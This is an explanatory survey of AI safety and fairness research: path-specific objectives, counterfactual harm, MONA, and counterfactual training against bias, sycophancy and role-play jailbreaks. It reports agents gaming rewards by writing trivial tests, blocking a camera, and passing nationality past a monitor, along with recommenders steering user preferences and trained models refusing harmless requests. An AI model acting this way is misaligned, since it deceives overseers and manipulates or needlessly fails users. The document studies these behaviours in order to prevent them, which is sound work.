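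Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to train agents without this incentive. Developers first have to decide which parts of the environment are delicate, meaning that they are both

- subtle, so that it is hard to specify a reward for them, and
- manipulable, so that deliberate actions can easily have bad results.

A person's political beliefs are a plausible example of something that is hard to include in an agent's reward. Nobody can write down which beliefs a recommender should promote, and it might be unethical to try. In other cases the obstacle is legal or practical. Rewarding a trading system for moving a share price might amount to market manipulation, and an agent that can rewrite its own reward function might remove the penalty for rewriting it.

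Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward doesn't solve the problem, because an agent rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing people's opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore change how much credit the agent gets for its effects.

### Scoring an action as if the variable had taken its natural course

Let Z be the delicate variable, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Z(a) is the value Z would take after a. The two objectives are

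- ordinary: U(a, Z(a))
- path-specific: U(a, Z(ā))

The path-specific objective counts every effect of the agent's action except those it has by changing the delicate variable Z. This is the nested counterfactual that Nabi and Shpitser used for admissions, with the action in place of gender and Z in place of department choice. They used it to limit the effect along unfair paths, whereas Farquhar and colleagues have the agent maximize the effect along the permitted ones.

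For example, suppose a recommender shows a user one post a week for two weeks. She clicks on 40% of gardening posts and 30% of angry political posts. An angry post in the first week would raise her interest in such posts to 70%, while a gardening post would change nothing. In the second week, the system shows whatever she then likes best. If the default is that her interests stay as they are, the expected numbers of clicks are:

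| First post | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Angry politics | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |

The ordinary agent shows the angry post first because the post changes the user's interests in a way that increases the agent's reward. The path-specific objective doesn't count that gain, so an agent trained on it starts with the gardening post.

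The developer has to estimate the natural course of Z, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do it:

- Policy baseline. Simulate what would happen to Z under a different policy that the developer trusts. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- State baseline. Write a rule for how Z usually changes by itself.
- Fixed state. Assume that Z stays at its present or initial value, which is reasonable if it changes little.

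The estimate of Z must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to manipulate Z. If the developer used the actual values of Z under the agent's own behavior, the method would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some earlier proposals are special cases. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's original preferences, which amounts to a fixed state.

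### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The ice cream melts if the agent takes the long route. A person is blocking the short route, beside a river, and the agent can barge into them. The person's position is the delicate variable.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
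|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent with a fixed state evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Under that assumption, barging gains nothing and the short way is blocked, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

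A developer could instead subtract 11 points for barging, which would leave the ordinary agent with −1. Farquhar and colleagues agree that this would work here. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, so they use the penalty only to judge the results.

They also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and therefore sometimes pushes the person in by accident. The person's present position is then in the river, so the path-specific agent takes the short way. With the penalty included, this earns 10 − 11 = −1, compared with 1 − 11 = −10 for the long way. This agent averaged 1.43 without the penalty and 0.9 with it.

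The agent can benefit from the person being in the river, as long as it didn't put them there for that purpose. It also has no reason to pull them out, because the objective leaves out both helpful and harmful influence on the person's position.

### Recommendations and drifting tastes

The larger experiment uses a simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. A population of small neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user and earns a reward of 1 per click. Users who click visit more often, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst.

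This replacement step can reward a network for having made its users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let networks influence their loyalty, since a service may reasonably win loyalty by being good. They scored the networks as if preferences had followed their natural course, and used those scores to decide which networks to copy. They tried all three estimates of that course: the users' starting preferences, preferences simulated under random recommendations, and a rule by which each user's liking for their favorite topic grows slightly at each step.

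All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts over 2,000 steps, and the policy baseline did slightly better. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. The curves average 100 runs.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, even when it has no incentive to change their preferences. An earlier remedy, moving each network to a different group of users at every step, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommendations more accurate.

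### Side effects and missing experiments

The method is safe only if the delicate variable has a third property, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at the variable are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even being used as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences from many directions. But they also note that if the posts a user finds most interesting happen to radicalize her, a recommender trained only to interest her will radicalize her anyway. A single example can show that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. The simulation can't settle this question for real users because its designers assumed that exposure changes tastes.

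Experiments alone also can't identify the path-specific effect over more than one step. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user more loyal. Her loyalty brings more clicks, which the objective should count, but it also changes which articles she sees and therefore her tastes, which the objective should ignore. Separating these effects requires knowing how she would click if she had become loyal but her tastes had developed as though she had not. The same obstacle arose with the applicant who would have had to choose a department both as a woman and as a man.

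In a simulation, developers can rerun the same events with one thing changed. Outside a simulation, they have to add assumptions or use rough estimates. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to manipulate, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's action. A bad estimate can still lead the agent to choose poorly.

Developers also need a correct causal graph and a way to observe the delicate variable, which is hard when that variable is a person's beliefs. Deciding which variables are delicate is an ethical choice, much like deciding which paths from gender to a hiring decision are unfair.

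### A common source with path-specific fairness

The path-specific objectives paper cites no fairness research. Farquhar and colleagues take their definition from a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl on direct and indirect effects, and the result on experiments from a 2005 paper by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. They say other researchers have used path-specific effects mainly in medicine, and cite a 2018 study that used them to choose treatments.

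However, two of the three authors, Carey and Everitt, knew the fairness work and had cited Nabi and Shpitser a year earlier in *Agent Incentives*. That paper also mentions a 2019 study in which Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser chose policies subject to limits on path-specific effects, which is close to what the 2022 paper does. Shpitser also co-wrote the 2005 result and the medical study.

A common source in causal inference is therefore the best-supported explanation. Carey and Everitt may also have got the idea of using path-specific effects from fairness research, but the 2022 paper doesn't credit that research.

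### Counterfactual harm

A path-specific objective removes the reward for using a delicate variable, but it doesn't measure whether anyone ends up worse off. In the same year, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a measure of that. The harm of an action is the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action:

- harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

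Here U is the person's own utility, and the average is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is defined the same way with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a survival rate of 80%.

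| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that maximizes survival is indifferent between them. Treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of them would have died anyway, so its harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues subtract λ × harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

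In a model of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, the dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg. A lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while lowering the average effect by only 2%.

They also prove that no objective based only on observed outcomes can avoid needless harm in every environment, because the same outcome statistics are consistent with different amounts of harm. For example, the 20% of patients who die after treatment 2 might all have died without it, for a harm of 0, or might all have survived, for a harm of 0.2. Kilbertus and colleagues' proof about observational fairness criteria uses a similar idea.

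Measuring harm therefore requires a causal model. When developers lack one, Richens and colleagues suggest penalizing the largest harm consistent with the data. For these treatments, that limit is the smaller of the survival rate without treatment (50%) and the death rate with it (20%). The limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so this cautious penalty doesn't distinguish between them.

In an appendix, Richens and colleagues compare their measure of harm with path-specific fairness and path-specific objectives, because all three use a baseline to evaluate decisions. They point out that an agent with a path-specific objective is indifferent to harm along the paths it may use. In the ice cream example, the objective doesn't penalize an accidental push, but a harm measure based on the person's welfare would.

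### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that developers have listed. *MONA*, whose name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, uses the same analysis of incentives but needs no list. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step:

- reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

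An overseer approves each step according to how useful they expect it to be later. The agent can thus learn plans that look good to the overseer, but gets no credit for what its later steps earn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all later states and rewards.

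MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing those tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors trivial tests because their total reward is 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA scores the first step at 0.9 either way, so it doesn't reward making the tests easy. In the actual experiment, the ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

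Another experiment resembles a fairness audit. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality and kept the correct answer the same, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score hardly changed, and it did about as well as possible without nationality.

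As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets, an attribute survived an attempt to remove it. Here, the information got through because the second step's reward depended on it. Shortening the agent's horizon removed the incentive to pass it on.

The protection failed when the approval depended on real outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary came from letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result, and the agent again learned to pass on nationality. Similarly, the baseline in a path-specific objective must not depend on what the agent does.

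The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in, so an agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original team's released results to confirm that 91.5% of the ordinary agent's episodes ended in this kind of cheating. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

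That approval came from a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little chance to cheat, so the run doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

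Even with good approval, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan that the overseer fails to recognize. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered this too great a drawback for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct their misbehavior. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a single flattering answer earns its reward immediately.

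## From gender-swapped sentences to sycophancy

Researchers have reduced sycophancy by altering only the user's opinion in a prompt and training the model to answer as it would have without the change. Fairness researchers were already using a similar method for gender in 2018.

### Training on a gender-swapped copy

Coreference resolution is working out which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with patients", "she" refers to the physician. A system that has learned to associate secretaries with women may pick the secretary.

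In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested for this with WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Each sentence has one version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun, and the pronoun's gender never helps to find the right answer. Three quite different systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the right answer fitted the gender stereotype.

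The training data were one cause. In OntoNotes, the text collection used to train the systems, over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. Mentions of men are also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

Zhao and colleagues therefore made a second copy of the training text with male and female references swapped, and trained on both copies. The correct links between words are the same in both. If "doctor" goes with "he" in 80 sentences and with "she" in 20, the swapped copy has 20 and 80, and the combined text has 100 of each. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines the general method and calls it counterfactual data augmentation. The method assumes that a proper swap leaves the correct answer unchanged.

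The table shows the neural system's scores on the harder half of WinoBias, where only knowledge of the world can settle the answer.

| Training | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 |
| Names hidden, debiased word vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 7.9 |
| Names hidden, swapped copy added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 5.9 |
| All of these | 63.9 | 62.8 | 1.1 |

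Combining the swapped copy with the debiased vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues almost closed the gap, but the average of the two scores rose only from 62.7 to 63.4. The system had been using the stereotype as a clue, so it lost points where the stereotype gave the right answer and gained them where it gave the wrong one. On ordinary text its score fell from 67.7 to 66.3, and nearly all of that drop came from hiding the names.

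### Names and impossible swaps

Names need special treatment because swapping only pronouns turns "John went to his house" into "John went to her house". Zhao and colleagues replaced every name with a placeholder before swapping gendered words. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "Mary likes her mother Jan", which becomes "E1 likes his father E2". But a model trained on placeholders learns nothing about names, and résumé screeners respond to names.

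Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2019) developed a version that handles names. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it swaps the gender of words for people at random, while the original method essentially doubles the training data. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) calls this counterfactual data substitution, because the swapped sentence replaces the original. If each sentence has an even chance of being swapped, the 80 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she" become about 50 of each, and the text stays the same length.

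Some swaps produce nonsense, such as "he gave birth". Others depend on grammar, since "her" can become "him" or "his", and Zhao and colleagues had to use parts of speech to choose. Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that methods based on word lists are prone to ungrammatical sentences and miss words that aren't on the list. They trained a model to write the swapped versions instead.

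### Penalizing different outputs

Adding a swapped copy of a sentence to the training data trains a model on both versions, but the training objective doesn't compare the model's two outputs. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) added that comparison in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their ordinary classifier for toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their test, a narrow form of counterfactual fairness, covers only swaps of identity words in a text.

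Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, minimizes

- Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ | g(x) − g(x′) |

Here J is the usual loss, f(x) is the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, and x′ is the same comment with a different identity word. The logit, g(x), is the number the model converts into a probability. A probability of 98% corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and 2% to about −3.9, so with λ = 1 the pair above adds a penalty of 7.8. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two logits, not on the correct label.

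The researchers compared the penalty with adding swapped copies to the training data and with blindness, which replaces every identity word with the same token. They trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and used 35 identity words for the swaps, not including "Christian".

| Comment | Ordinary training | Blindness | Swapped copies | Penalty, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 98% | 61% | 82% | 14% |
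| Some people are straight | 2% | 61% | 11% | 14% |
| Some people are Muslim | 46% | 61% | 24% | 14% |
| Some people are Christian | 4% | 16% | 2% | 14% |

On real non-toxic comments, changing the identity word moved the ordinary classifier's prediction by 14.0 percentage points on average. Training on swapped copies reduced this only to 12.7 points, while the penalty with λ = 5 reduced it to 0.2. Every method had about the same overall accuracy as ordinary training. For identity words outside the training list, the average change fell only from 9.1 points to 7.6 at best, so the model had mostly learned to ignore the listed words.

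The classifier also learned to ignore identity terms where they mattered. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, and Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. With λ = 5, the classifier missed 83 comments that the ordinary one had classified correctly. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals.

The researchers tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where such pairs should be rare. The classifier still treated toxic comments almost identically whichever group they named. During training, the vectors for the identity words had moved close together, with an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.25 under ordinary training. The model could hardly tell the words apart, so it could not respond to them in toxic comments while ignoring them in non-toxic ones.

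### Opinions that carry no information

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, applied a similar idea to the user's opinion. They first asked Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, whether it agreed with claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model disagreed almost every time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

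To build training data, the researchers turned examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. They put each claim in a message from an invented professor, who gives his name, age and university and says whether he agrees. The correct reply depends only on the claim. Since the researchers chose at random whether the claim was true and whether the professor agreed, 100 examples would contain about 25 of each combination, and his opinion would not help predict the correct reply. This resembles the substitution version of gender swapping, with a random opinion in place of a random gender.

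The researchers dropped any claim that the model misjudged when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't reliably classify a claim as true or false, the correct replies seem to agree with the professor at random, so it may learn to guess. The 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right on the false sums with this filter, but behaved erratically without it.

After 1,000 training steps, the four models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on matters of opinion, such as politics. The larger models also rejected the false sums almost every time, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had passed the filter by guessing.

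The sums test only whether a model can disagree with a user who is wrong, so a model that disagreed with everybody would also have passed. The researchers didn't test correct sums because the models, especially the small ones, couldn't reliably recognize them even when the prompt included no user opinion. The training data make it less likely that the models learned to disagree with everybody, since half the claims in the data were true and always disagreeing would have been a poor strategy.

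### Repeating the answer to the plain question

Wei and colleagues needed to know which claims were true. Chua and colleagues removed that requirement by using the model's own answer to the plain question as the target, along with the step-by-step reasoning that led to it.

They were concerned about reasoning that omits the real cause of an answer. When a prompt pushes a model toward an answer, the model often writes a plausible argument for that answer without mentioning the push. In one example, GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock of capital goods would strengthen an economy because it might mean businesses were investing in newer technology. A reader could easily accept this argument, as with Claude's explanations in the hiring tests.

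They trained GPT-3.5 on 64 rewordings of one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, then tested it on new tasks and on eight cues it hadn't seen in training. A control model received the same amount of training on its own answers to plain questions. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. The second and seventh rows instead show how often the model changed its answer.

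| Cue | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A worked example has a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The model must explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| A bet's outcome conflicts with its odds | 34 | 33 | 25 |
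| Two answers change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average includes two cues missing from the table (a wrong argument and an irrelevant fact). Chua and colleagues give figures for these cues in two places, but the two cues appear to be swapped in one of them.

The effect of the new cues fell by 37% on average. The control accounts for about a third of that, so some of the gain came from the extra training alone. The training didn't help when the cue was a swap of two answers. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because a swap contains no text for the model to learn to ignore. The training also didn't make the model more consistent across ten rewordings of the same question, which don't favor any answer.

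The researchers also read 439 biased responses without knowing which model had written them, and rated how convincing the reasoning was. Biased responses with convincing reasoning made up 27.2% of the original model's responses and 15.1% of the trained model's. The training never required anyone to judge whether the reasoning was right, which makes it useful for problems too hard for people to check.

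### Matching outputs or matching activations

Irpan and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the same consistency. Chua and colleagues' method matches what the model writes, while activation consistency training matches the model's activations as it reads the prompt.

Take the plain prompt "What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5", and an altered prompt that puts "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of it. Let y be the original model's answer to the plain prompt, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The output method minimizes

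- −Σₜ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to each token. Suppose y is simply "(A)". If the model gives "(A)" a probability of 0.2 after reading the altered prompt, the loss is 1.61. If training raises this to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

The activation method minimizes

- the average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(altered)ₜ,ₗ − h₀(plain)ₜ,ₗ‖²

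where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ that of the original model. If one layer encodes the last token of the question as (3, 1) in the plain prompt and (3, 4) in the altered one, this position contributes 9 to the sum. The target h₀ stays fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing how it reads the plain prompt. The comparison covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, here the question itself. When the researchers tried to match activations at every position, training became unstable.

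Before training, they checked that matching activations could work. They ran the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on altered prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised this to only 65%.

The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested on MMLU questions. The third column gives results for a version of DPO that trains the model to prefer its answer to the plain prompt over its answer to the altered one.

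| Model | Before training | DPO | Matching activations | Matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

Both methods improved the four Gemma models by 10 to 15 points, and neither was clearly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to improve because it already resisted most suggestions. Matching outputs improved it by 3.2 points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions by 1.2 points. Matching activations improved it by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 2.5 points.

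The results depend heavily on whose answers the model is trained to copy. Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on the answers GPT-3.5 had written for Chua and colleagues' study. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the user's suggestion less often than before training. A model trained on its own answers can't pick up a weaker model's mistakes, and the developer doesn't have to rewrite the training answers when the rules for good answers change.

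The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. Training on activations hardly lowered the output loss. So a model can learn to answer as if the expert had never been mentioned while still representing the remark internally. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' bilingual model behaved like one that had no knowledge of Korean while still storing the language.

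### The same training against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, for example by wrapping a harmful request in a role-play. Irpan and colleagues treated the wrapping, like the user's opinion, as something that should not change the response. They trained on 830 to 1,330 cases in which a model refused the plain request but complied with the wrapped one.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. Matching outputs also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On one set of these, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Matching activations stopped fewer jailbreaks, leaving success rates of 52.2% and 24.0%, but the model still answered 95.2% of that set. Combining the methods gave about the same result as matching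 outputs alone.

The figures for harmless requests come from only 86 and 105 prompts, chosen to be tricky, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would be refused. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless requests that developers normally mix in to prevent overcautious refusals, and they expect that adding them would help.

### One penalty for flattery and discrimination

Chat assistants learn from reward models and can pick up sycophancy from them. Wei and colleagues describe sycophancy as a basic form of reward hacking. If a reward model gives "The answer is 4" a score of 0.5 and "You're right, the answer is 4" a score of 0.8, the assistant will learn to add "You're right."

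Chaoqi Wang and colleagues proposed causal reward models in 2025 to correct reward scores directly. They add an invariance penalty, which discourages the reward model from changing its score when an irrelevant variable changes, and apply it to both sycophancy and discrimination. Under this penalty, a score that rises with a compliment is the same kind of error as a score that depends on a person's gender, though developers still have to decide which variables are irrelevant.

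### When the two prompts should get different answers

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat its plain answer whether or not that answer is right. On the hardest of Chua and colleagues' training sets, the original model answered 58.6% of the questions correctly. If the questions had four options, a random suggestion would be right a quarter of the time. In about 10% of the examples, then, the training would teach the model to keep a wrong answer when the user's suggestion was right. Chua and colleagues can accept this because they want the model's reasoning to reflect what drives its answer, which is possible even if the model is consistently wrong. The problem is more serious for safety. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only cases where the plain response was good.

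Sycophancy training also needs a plain prompt, whose response is assumed to be correct, because it changes only the response to the altered prompt. With gender there is no neutral version, only two alternatives, and Garg and colleagues' penalty pulls the predictions for both toward each other. That is why the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 2% to 14%. Sycophancy training doesn't apply to the order of answer choices, because no order is the plain one. A two-way penalty like Garg's might apply, since any two orders make a pair, but it would not determine which answer to keep.

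The hardest cases are those where the cue should change the answer, like the identity word in an insult. After Chua and colleagues' training, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, as when someone wants a misspelled quotation copied faithfully. Gupta and colleagues raised the same objection about users whose suggestions are correct.

Some of the random suggestions in Chua and colleagues' training data are correct, because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, not opposed to it. In the pairs Irpan and colleagues describe, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so a model could fit them partly by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. Their sycophancy test wouldn't reveal this because its suggestions are also wrong, but a test with correct suggestions would.

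### A common source in robustness research

Garg and colleagues adapted counterfactual logit pairing, a fairness method, from adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 robustness method by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. Adversarial logit pairing was designed to protect classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to fool a model. Garg and colleagues also describe training on altered copies as standard practice in computer vision, where developers use it to make a model ignore an object's position or orientation.

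In their sycophancy papers, Irpan and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both cite a 2020 study by Xie and colleagues on consistency regularization, which trained models to make the same prediction for an example and an altered copy. Chua and colleagues also cite a 2019 study on adversarial robustness. Neither group cites gender swapping or logit pairing. The best explanation for the similarity between consistency training and these fairness methods is therefore that both fields drew on robustness research.

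It is harder to tell where Wei and colleagues got their method. They cite neither gender swapping nor consistency regularization, and they compare their work with studies of how prompts sway language models and of fine-tuning on synthetic data. Making a variable independent of the label is simple enough that they could have thought of it on their own.
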